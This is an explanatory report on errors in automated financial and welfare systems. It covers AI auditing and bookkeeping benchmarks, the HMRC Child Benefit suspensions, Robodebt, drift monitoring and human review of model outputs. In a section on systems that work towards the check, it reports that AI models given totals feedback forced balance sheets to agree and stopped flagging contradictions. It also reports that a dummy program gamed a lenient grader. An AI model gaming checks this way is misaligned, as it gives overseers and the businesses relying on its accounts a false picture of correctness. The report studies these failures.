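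Starling had no method for testing the screening software and no record that anyone had tested it. A simple test would have been to enter an invented customer with the name of a sanctioned person living abroad and check for an alert. In March 2021, however, the FCA told Starling that it was screening only against people with known links to Britain, contrary to the bank's own policy. The fine of £28,959,426 also covers a separate breach, in which the bank opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after accepting a ban on doing so.

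Neither case depended on AI, and a better model for judging transactions or matching names would not have helped. Both gaps existed from the day the systems started, unlike errors caused by later changes in the law or the data.

### Tests on cases like the old ones

An organisation that tests a system only on familiar cases may not learn how well it handles others. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) illustrates this with malha, a test environment that generates a full year of records for an invented Brazilian company, including invoices, a ledger and tax filings. The program then plants defects and recalculates the later totals, so that most of the defects leave the books internally consistent. A rule can still find a duplicated entry by comparing records, but a private purchase booked as a business expense may leave no trace in the figures, so an auditor has to recognise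 it from the description.

The study assigns each mistake a cost in Brazilian reais (R$). A false alarm costs R$250 for the time someone spends on it, and a missed defect costs what would be owed under Brazilian law. For defects that need judgement, that cost is the amount at stake plus a 75% fine, multiplied by the chance of an audit. With R$40,000 at stake and a 15% chance of an audit, a miss costs 0.15 × 1.75 × 40,000 = R$10,500, as much as 42 false alarms. Theodoro and Theodoro assumed the 15% chance and also calculated results for 5% and 40%.

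Three studies compared AI agents with fixed rules. The table gives the average loss per company in reais at the 15% audit rate. In the second and third studies, the agent started from the findings of a basic set of rules, and the companies' records included scanned documents.

| Test | No audit | Fixed rules | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 30 companies, two agents | 24,360 | 9,140 | 12,331 and 13,955 |
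| Second study, 30 companies, basic rules, clean scans | 39,086 | 15,719 | 5,699 |
| Same companies, stronger rules, clean scans | 39,086 | 108 | 5,699 |
| Same companies, stronger rules, poor scans | 39,086 | 4,937 | 5,986 |
| Third study, 60 new companies, stronger rules, clean scans | 26,430 | 682 | 7,134 |
| Same companies, stronger rules, poor scans | 26,430 | 4,514 | 7,458 |
| 30 companies with reworded defects, stronger rules, clean scans | 23,617 | 15,426 | 7,912 |

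In the second study, the agent outperformed the basic rules, which could not read scans, but it had no lead over rules that could read them and had four additional tests for problems such as private expenses. On poor scans, the remaining difference between the agent and the improved rules was too small to be sure of.

The bottom row shows that rules can do well on familiar test cases and still miss most defects when the wording changes. On clean scans with the original wording, the stronger rules found 121 of 123 defects. Theodoro and Theodoro acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they wrote the rules and the defects from the same list of keywords. When they reworded four types of defect to avoid the keywords, the same rules found 15 of 75 defects. A company that had tested its rules only on the original wording would have had good reason to trust them.

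The agent found 46 of those 75 defects, but this does not show that it understood the documents better. One of the rewordings changed only a date format, from numbers with slashes to a day, month name and year. The rules could not read the new format and missed all 15 of those defects, while the agent found them all. On the three types whose meaning was harder to recognise, the agent found 20 of 45. The date defects accounted for more than the agent's whole advantage. Without them, the rules were cheaper by R$927 per company, though that difference could be chance. Adding one line to the rules would probably have fixed the date problem, but someone first had to know that the format existed.

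Familiar test cases also misled Theodoro and Theodoro about the agents. Earlier drafts claimed that an agent that could see images of poorly scanned pages did better than rules working from ordinary text recognition, and that it found more defects in scans than the same model without images. In the companies they had used, however, the number of scanned documents rose with the number of defects in the scans, so an agent could have taken the count as a hint. They then generated 60 new companies with 20 scans each, regardless of how many defects the scans had. The agent's R$5,084 advantage over the rules became a R$888 deficit, and its R$2,163 advantage over the same model without images became a R$3 deficit. Both new results are compatible with no difference, and Theodoro and Theodoro retracted both claims.

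Theodoro and Theodoro call all three of their studies exploratory, meaning that the results suggest hypotheses but don't confirm them. In the first study, the agents could open a file that named the types of defect, and they did so in most of the audited runs. In the second, Theodoro and Theodoro devised many of the comparisons after looking at the data. For the third, they committed in advance to the condition that a separate program must be able to find every planted defect, and it found 121 of 123. They downgraded the whole study, even though leaving out the two affected companies would not have changed any of the main findings, whereas the owners of most internal checks can waive the consequences of a failure.

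The third study also suggests that the rules were weakest at reading poor scans. When an AI model only transcribed these scans and the rules did the rest, the loss fell from R$4,514 to R$682, the same loss as on clean scans. An agent that instead worked after the rules found 9 more defects but raised 123 more false alarms.

### Systems that work towards the check

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear all differences between the ledger and the bank, and a customer's payment for a desk is £50 short. The agent could trace the shortfall to the customer's complaint about a scratch, or it could just record the £50 as a discount. The accounts would reconcile either way, and recording a discount is quicker.

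Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *FinBalance*. They gave six AI models 710 bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented businesses. For 480 bundles, the model had to write the ledger entries and a balance sheet, which states what the business owns and owes. The other 230 contained a deliberate contradiction, which the model had to report instead of producing a balance sheet. In one, a business charged a customer no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate, although a tax notice in the same bundle gave the Californian rate as 8.25%.

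The best model, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Several models wrote better entries than their balance sheets suggested. When a program added up DeepSeek Chat's entries, 47% of the resulting balance sheets were right, compared with only 7% of the ones the model reported itself. Tumpati and colleagues therefore used the program to show models where their balance sheets differed from the totals of their own entries, and let them revise their answers once. This feedback did not reveal the right figures.

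They tested this on a smaller set of 143 bundles with three models. The share of fully correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the models became worse at reporting contradictions. Detection fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 23 of the bundles contained contradictions, so these drops amount to about 3, 4 and 12 bundles, and Gemini's could be due to chance. With a second round of feedback, Gemini's detection fell by 22 points in total, a statistically significant drop, while its balance sheets improved only slightly more.

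This probably happened because a model that had overlooked a contradiction received only a list of differences between totals. Nothing in the feedback indicated that the documents themselves might be wrong, so the model revised its figures until they agreed. A company that judged the feedback by whether the balance sheets balanced would have seen only the improvement. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the loss was smallest for the model best at spotting contradictions, so the loss may be smaller for current models.

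Even without feedback, detection depended on the kind of contradiction. Across all six models, a bank statement whose closing balance did not match its transactions was identified in 98% of attempts. The models identified tax charged under the wrong jurisdiction's rules in only 37% of attempts, and a claim for recoverable tax without supporting documents in 23%. The hardest cases included ones that a tax inspector would care about most. Some arithmetic errors were also hard to identify, since the models caught an invoice whose total did not add up in only 60% of attempts.

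In the smaller set, 52% of Gemini's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions to cite correctly changed this by only 1.4 points. Totals calculated from these entries could be perfect, but if an inspector asked for evidence, the company would hand over the wrong documents for about half of them.

A program can also pass a check without doing the work. In malha, a finding originally counted as correct if it named the right type of defect and cited at least one correct record. Theodoro and Theodoro wrote a program that had no information about the accounts, reported every type of defect and cited every record that might be relevant. It was credited with 66 of the 71 defects. When they allowed only three citations per finding, it was credited with one. The agents had not been relying on this loophole, since the same limit barely changed the result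 of the agent examined most closely. The researchers could not tell this from the score alone and had to change the check to find out.

### What stronger models still get wrong

An early test of AI bookkeeping, AccountingBench, showed how errors build up. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, had AI models keep a year of accounts for a real software company. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those of human accountants, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). A company that tried the models for only that month would probably have been satisfied. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

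Those models are now out of date. Newer tests use different tasks, so their results do not directly show how much models have improved. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of experts' criteria across 160 tasks at 10 simulated companies. On the scanned Treasury records, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 64.8% of attempts. Most failed attempts by the ten agents gave a wrong number rather than no answer, so a check only for whether an answer was present would have caught few of them.

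MBABench-2.0 gives the most detail on why current agents fail. It has 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person about 33 hours. The best agent passed 16% of them, but a pass requires good layout and formulas that others can follow, as well as accuracy. On accuracy alone, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks of at least medium difficulty and 45% of the hardest.

Poeltl and colleagues examined every workbook with a wrong answer and sorted the causes:

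| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that leaves it out |
| Failure to deliver a working file | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Recording a tax payment as money received |
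| No check for implausible results | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

Among the 12 stronger agents, which used Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, and errors in building or delivering the file caused 13%. Among the eight weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer errors in building and delivering files, but about as many errors in reading and judgement.

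Internal checks are best at finding files that do not work and sums that do not add up. Suppose a company's checks caught every error in building or delivery and nothing else. They would stop 47 of every 100 wrong workbooks from the weaker agents but only 13 of every 100 from the stronger ones. The stronger agents produce fewer wrong workbooks, but each one is more likely to pass.

In one of the harder tasks, the agents had to build ten years of daily accounts for a company and answer 130 questions about them. One question was how much cash the company had received from shareholders. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave 933.6 million, the total balance of shareholders' capital. That balance belongs in the accounts and agrees with the figures around it, so checking the totals would not have revealed the error.

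## What happens when the context changes

A system can give right answers for years and then start giving wrong ones, although nobody has changed it. Context shift is a change in the law, the data, the population or the use of a system that makes its built-in assumptions false. For example, software that left VAT off a private school's fees was right until Britain began charging 20% VAT on fees for terms from January 2025. The shop's chocolate snack is not an example of context shift, because it had the wrong tax code from its first day on sale.

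### Five kinds of change

We can use the invented loan model to distinguish two kinds of change. Let *x* stand for the facts about an applicant and *y* for whether the applicant defaults. P(*x*) is how common each set of facts is among applicants, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of default for someone with those facts. The model estimates P(*y*|*x*) from past loans.

If P(*x*) changes, the mix of cases changes. Suppose 10% of past applicants had missed a payment, and the figure rises to 30% after the bank joins a price comparison website. If all applicants spend 30% of their income on debts, their average default risk rises from 5.4% to 6.6%, and three times as many files go to the underwriters. The model's estimates of 4.7% for a clean record and 10.9% for a missed payment may still be right. They become doubtful if the website also attracts people to whom the bank has rarely lent, such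 as self-employed workers with irregular income.

If P(*y*|*x*) changes, the same facts lead to a different outcome. Suppose unemployment rises, so that *z* should now start at −3.0 instead of −3.6. The applicant with the clean record now has a default risk of 8.3%, but the application form is unchanged, so the model still outputs 4.7% and the bank still approves the loan within minutes.

A new law can also make the old answer wrong, usually on a known date, but that date can be awkward to program. British schools had to charge VAT on fees for terms starting in January 2025 or later, including fees that parents paid on or after 29 July 2024. A school that switched its software to 20% on 1 January would have left the tax off spring-term invoices that parents had paid in the autumn.

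Sometimes a data source changes but the database field keeps the same name. In March 2020 the US government paused repayments on federal student loans, and after the pause it kept missed payments off credit reports until the autumn of 2024. A borrower could therefore have a clean record in 2024 despite having paid nothing for months. After reporting resumed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2025 that more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers had lost over 100 points from their credit scores. A lender that built its model on files from the years in between would have estimated the risk of borrowers with clean records without data on missed payments for federal student loans, a large category of debt.

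Finally, an organisation can put a system to a new use. Suppose a tax authority uses a fraud score to pick returns for an inspector to read, then decides to use it to stop refunds as well. The score is as accurate as before, but a false positive that once wasted an hour of an inspector's time now stops a taxpayer's refund.

### Why the errors stay hidden

Like the shop, the school would pass its own checks and learn of its mistake from someone outside. If HMRC opened an inquiry in September 2026, the school would already have filed six wrong quarterly returns. If its fees were £1 million a quarter, it would owe £1 million in VAT, one sixth of £6 million, before deducting any VAT on its own purchases.

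Loan defaults and tax audits come long after the original decision, and this delay hides all five kinds of change. Some feedback never comes. The bank does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a tax authority that mostly audits the returns its program flags will find few of the errors the program misses.

Systems that stop payments get faster feedback because people phone when they lose money. Even so, HMRC suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it before it changed its approach.

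### The Child Benefit pilot

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in Britain. After a family's first claim, HMRC may have no further contact with them until the child turns 16, so it depends on parents to report a move abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find parents who had moved abroad without reporting it.

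The Home Office, which runs the border, holds passenger details that airlines send before departure. These details show who planned to travel, so someone who cancels at the last minute still appears to have left. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived.

In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks in the past year. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and cleared another 527 who seemed to have a continuing job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence. It found that 2,245 of them (61%) were ineligible.

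HMRC considered this a success, since its other Child Benefit inquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases. It projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the government normally expects. However, even with the PAYE check in place, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC stopped had been entitled to them.

### What changed at the rollout

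At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff planned the full rollout. The experienced officers they had counted on were delayed, so temporary staff had to do the work. The PAYE check needs judgement, for instance to tell a salary from a pension. HMRC considered it too complicated for the temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. It also introduced a 14-page form with 73 questions for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which covers most of Europe.

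In another change, which HMRC had not planned, the Home Office matched claimants against five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer period included more trips, so it probably also included more trips with no recorded return. Some of the absences were from before the child was born.

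No senior official was responsible for approving these changes. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the results, and HMRC did not tell the board about the changes. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with the Home Office allows technical changes without a formal review if the purpose stays the same.

The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* quotes an HMRC data protection assessment that the news site obtained under freedom of information law. In it, officials called the risk that travel data would wrongly flag families "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of the harm "minimal". Yet 46% of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot had proved wrong. According to the memorandum, HMRC last reviewed its assessment on 17 June 2025, a few weeks after the workshop.

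The officials thought appeals would correct any mistakes. In a separate assessment, they expected entitled families to face a small administrative burden and compared this with periodically asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility. That comparison is reasonable for a short form that arrives while payments continue, but less so for 73 questions after payments have stopped. An internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* listed "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as a benefit of suspension.

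Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One Belfast woman had flown to Italy and come home through Dublin, according to The Detail. Another had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The Home Office has no record of people who cross the land border from Ireland, and the rollout used only flight data, so it also missed the return of anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or train. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants under inquiry (90%) were entitled to their payments.

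HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had to act before a payment stopped. But those staff no longer looked at payroll records before the suspension, so they had little evidence to weigh against the travel data.

### What a cross-check is worth

An invented example shows why a second source of data matters. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants have moved abroad and are ineligible. A match with travel records flags 900 of them, as well as 990 (1%) of the 99,000 eligible claimants. A cross-check against payroll data then clears 792 of the flagged eligible claimants and 45 of the flagged ineligible ones.

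| | Ineligible claimants flagged | Eligible claimants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match alone | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Match and cross-check | 855 | 198 | 81% |

The match wrongly flags only one eligible claimant in 100, but there are 99 times as many eligible claimants as ineligible ones, so most of its flags are wrong. The cross-check spares 792 families a suspension, but it also lets 45 people keep money they are not entitled to.

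HMRC's real check was weaker. In the pilot it cleared 13% of the matches and raised the share of ineligible claimants from 54% to 61%. It cannot clear self-employed parents or parents without a job, because they do not appear in payroll records.

The rollout figures also suggest that moving the check explains only part of what went wrong. HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check in late October, and by mid-November it had cleared 5,327 claimants. If HMRC had run that version first, these families would have kept their payments, but about 9,000 other entitled families would still have lost theirs. Only about half of the remaining suspensions would have been correct, compared with 61% in the pilot.

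HMRC explains that during the rollout it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, so some ineligible claimants may have passed as eligible. The longer search period probably contributed too, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

### Why the error figures moved

HMRC's count of families whose Child Benefit it had wrongly suspended rose, fell and rose again. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC said it had restored payments in 17,048 cases (71%) and found 1,109 claimants ineligible by the end of December 2025. In March 2026 HMRC instead published figures of 13,700 restored cases and 9,600 ineligible claimants. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive John-Paul Marks to Parliament's Treasury Committee, gives the latest figures and restates those for earlier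 months.

| Position at | Eligible, as first published | Ineligible, as first published | Eligible, latest version | Ineligible, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | almost 15,000 | 1,019 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 13,700 | 9,600 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 14,400 | 9,300 |

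About 61% of the suspensions in closed cases were therefore wrong and 39% were right. About 100 cases were still open in July. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that an internal HMRC document had forecast that 64% would be right.

Part of the revision corrected a recording error in which HMRC had included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The larger change came from the order in which cases closed. Entitled families had good reason to reply quickly, but people who had left the country often did not reply, and HMRC closed most of those cases in January and February. Ineligible claimants made up 8% of closed cases at the end of December and 41% two months later.

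In the March letter, Marks presented the revision as evidence that the exercise had been more effective than earlier figures suggested. The revised figures do show that HMRC found more ineligible claimants, but even on those figures, more than 14,000 families lost payments they were entitled to.

The final figures could be too high or too low. HMRC treats people who never reply as ineligible, and some of them may have missed a letter. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of the findings against them on appeal, according to The Detail. But the telephone confirmations and the simplified PAYE check both favoured claimants.

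### How HMRC changed the scheme

HMRC stopped opening new inquiries at the end of October 2025, apologised, and restored and backdated the payments of families it found eligible. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It estimates the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the year.

When HMRC restarted the inquiries in March 2026, it restored the PAYE check before the first letter and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data. It excluded people in Northern Ireland who had left through Ireland, as well as cases where the child was born after the absence. Families now have at least a month to send evidence before their payments stop. HMRC opened 50 inquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

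By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 inquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. This looks better than 39%, and the final share could be higher if ineligible cases again take longer to close. However, Marks expects lower savings than the £350 million HMRC had announced, and one proposal is to make up the difference by searching a longer period of travel records. This time, HMRC would exclude absences from before the family's claim.

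MPs criticised the rollout but supported the idea. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called HMRC "cavalier with people's finances", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, opened its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and took written evidence until 3 July 2026. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reported that the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, had called the rollout "poorly managed" but the method promising. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* reported that the same committee had accused the government earlier in the year of lacking ambition in its use of data against fraud.

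### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, put familiar data to a new use. Australia pays unemployment and other benefits fortnightly, based on the claimant's income in that fortnight, but the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. Before then, the welfare department had compared the two sets of records for years, and officers investigated about 20,000 of the mismatches a year, for example by asking employers for payslips.

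Under Robodebt, the department asked claimants to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not supply payslips, which could be years old, software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income for them. The software averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates an entitlement of only A$50 a fortnight. It then calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although the true overpayment is zero.

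The averaged amounts add up to exactly A$26,000, so comparing them with the tax record would not reveal the mistake. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. A mismatch between the records had been a fair reason to ask questions, but the scheme treated it as proof of a debt.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required the department to use people's earnings in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might not comply. The Commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated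 decisions.

From 2017, long before the scheme ended, members of an outside appeals tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. The tribunal did not publish those decisions and the department did not appeal them, so no court examined the method for everyone else. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was invalid.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid or cancelled the debts and paid a further A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission's evidence led the victims to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

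### Tax law that is newer than the model

A version of the school's problem affects AI models that learn from text. Their training data covers tax law only up to a certain date, and Congress sometimes changes the law for a year already under way. In October 2024 the IRS announced a 2025 standard deduction of $15,000 for single filers. A law signed on 4 July 2025 raised it to $15,750, retroactive to January.

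A model whose training data ended in the spring of 2025 could have learned only the old figure. If it prepared a return for a single employee with a salary of $60,000, it would report taxable income of $45,000 instead of $44,250. At a 12% rate, the employee would pay $90 too much, and an arithmetic check would still pass, as it did for the shop.

Newer training data would not be enough. The deduction was $14,600 for 2024 and is $16,100 for 2026, so an agent that corrects three years of returns has to use the right figure for each year. It can look these figures up in an official source, but a model that learned one in training may use it without searching. A company can test for this with a few cases whose answers changed on a known date, and rerun them whenever the law or the model changes.

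The same law created a deduction for overtime pay, but it covers only the pay above the regular rate, such as the "half" in time and a half. The IRS left the standard wage form for 2025 unchanged, so many employees received no separate figure for this amount. Even with full knowledge of the new rule, an agent still has to work it out from their payslips.

### What monitoring can detect

Drift monitoring means comparing a system's current inputs, outputs or results with those from the time when its builders tested it. Lenders often use the population stability index. Analysts divide applicants into groups and compare each group's share when they built the model, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

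PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

In the comparison website example, the share of applicants with a missed payment rose from 10% to 30%, which gives a PSI of 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 calls for an investigation. The bank could calculate the PSI within days, without waiting for anyone to default.

If unemployment rises while the information in applications stays the same, the index stays at zero. The bank can detect the change sooner by counting early signs of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but it still needs some repayment results.

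| What changes | What monitoring can pick up early | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The cases that arrive | A shift in the make-up of the inputs | Whether the estimates for the new cases are right |
| The link between data and outcome | Early missed payments or complaints | Any change that has not yet affected results |
| The law | Nothing in the data, so someone has to follow legislation | A new rule that leaves inputs and outputs looking normal |
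| A data source | Sudden jumps, gaps or new values | A change that leaves the totals alike |
| The use of the system | Nothing, since data and scores are the same | The higher cost of each mistake |

The match rate that HMRC relied on shows the problem with totals. In the invented example, the match produced 1,890 flags, of which 900 were right. If the travel data changed so that the match still produced 1,890 flags but only 450 were right, the match rate would stay the same, but the share of correct flags would halve to 24%.

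Telephone calls were a better signal. The National Audit Office found that the ratio of weekly calls to open inquiries rose from 8% in the week of 22 September 2025 to 13% a week later. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October. It opened more than 14,000 of its inquiries after the first week at 13%. The signal was ambiguous, however, because the ratio had also reached 10% in August, when only 871 inquiries were open, and HMRC had expected more calls as it scaled up.

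The results of a small batch would have shown whether the pilot's results still held. If 46% of the flagged claimants had been eligible, as in the pilot before the PAYE check, the chance of finding 61 or more eligible claimants in a random 100 cases would have been less than 1 in 200. HMRC would have had to wait for all 100 cases to close, because entitled families reply first, and some people abroad would have kept receiving money in the meantime. HMRC had opened about 2,000 inquiries by mid-September, when it scaled up, and it began deciding cases in October.

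## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

HMRC staff had to act on every Child Benefit case before a payment stopped, yet thousands of entitled families lost their payments. To prevent an error, a reviewer must notice it and change the result. Experiments and field studies, many on lending, show that some reviewers do this well, while others miss errors or replace right answers with wrong ones.

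### The conditions of meaningful review

Meaningful review requires a person with enough information, time, competence and authority to change the result. The reviewer also needs some independence from the system's reasoning, because someone who sees only the data the system used is likely to repeat its mistakes.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about the case besides the output | HMRC staff suspend payments without looking at payroll records |
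| Time | Long enough to read that evidence | A tax officer clears 1,000 returns in eight hours |
| Competence | Enough knowledge to recognise a mistake | Temporary staff cannot tell a salary from a pension in payroll data |
| Authority | Power to change the result, and freedom to use it | A bank employee must refuse every loan above a 15% risk |
| Independence | A view of the case that does not start from the output | An official reads only an AI agent's summary of the file |

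Reviewers may not use their formal authority to overrule a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that they may hesitate for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to be right. An underwriter who approves a loan against the model's recommendation will have to explain the decision if the borrower defaults, whereas one who followed the model can cite its score.

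EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A reviewer can meet all five conditions in the table and still make the results worse, so an organisation has to measure how its reviewers affect the results.

### What people do with a risk score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. It is closely related to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little.

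Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested how people use a risk score. They had 732 people, recruited online, estimate the default risk on real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. Each person judged 40 loans. Some worked alone, while others saw a statistical model's estimate. If *p* is the estimated probability of default, and *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, each estimate scored

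1 − (*p* − *y*)²

An estimate of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| Who made the estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| People who also learned the outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
| People who made their own estimate first, then saw the model's and could revise | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

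Seeing the model's estimate made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying it every time. To improve on the model, they had to tell when it was right and when it was wrong, and most could not. Their confidence did not show how accurate they were, and in two groups the more confident people did worse. Only people who also saw an explanation of the estimate relied on it more when it was more accurate. The same kind of explanation had the opposite effect in a parallel experiment, where 1,156 people judged whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release.

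Making an estimate first helped in both experiments, probably because people formed their own view and could learn from the comparison. Learning the outcomes made people's estimates worse. After seeing that each borrower had either repaid or defaulted, many began estimating 0% or 100%.

The experiment on defendants also showed that people can apply a score unevenly. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people working alone did, participants moved about 50% of the way towards its estimate if the defendant was Black, but only 12% if the defendant was white. Most of this gap disappeared when participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's.

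These participants were not loan officers, and they had only the seven facts about each loan that the model used, so they had no other evidence to correct it with. But experts with more evidence can also be misled. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience, even though they could examine the image themselves.

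### When adding a person helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results across tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary.

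Most of the AI in those experiments is now out of date. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies for it.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | *g* = +0.64 | *g* = +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people or AI alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
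| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure is less well supported, because most of the 420 papers it covers did not test AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is still informative.

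The averages combine opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, adding a person reduced performance where the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54), but where the person was better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

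This is a problem for review as organisations usually practise it, because a bank has the most reason to automate decisions that its software already makes better than its staff. But measures such as accuracy weight all mistakes equally. A reviewer who introduces errors into ten small tax returns and stops one wrongful £5 million payment lowers accuracy but may be well worth employing.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading of the 2024 results. Its re-analysis of the same 74 papers found that only a minority of the experiments gave people a chance to learn, for example by telling them how cases turned out. Combined human–AI results were somewhat better in those experiments, though the difference was tentative. The experiment on Lending Club loans points the other way, and a lender would have to wait years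 to give reviewers such feedback.

People and software could also divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too. In a tax department, software could check the arithmetic on every return while a person compares unusual products with the legal definitions.

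### Loan officers who can overrule a model

Loan officers can telephone an applicant, which most participants in these experiments could not do. But people do not always judge difficult cases well. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex and risky ones, the kind many lenders send to an underwriter. However, the experiment compared people with software and did not test people reviewing the software's decisions.

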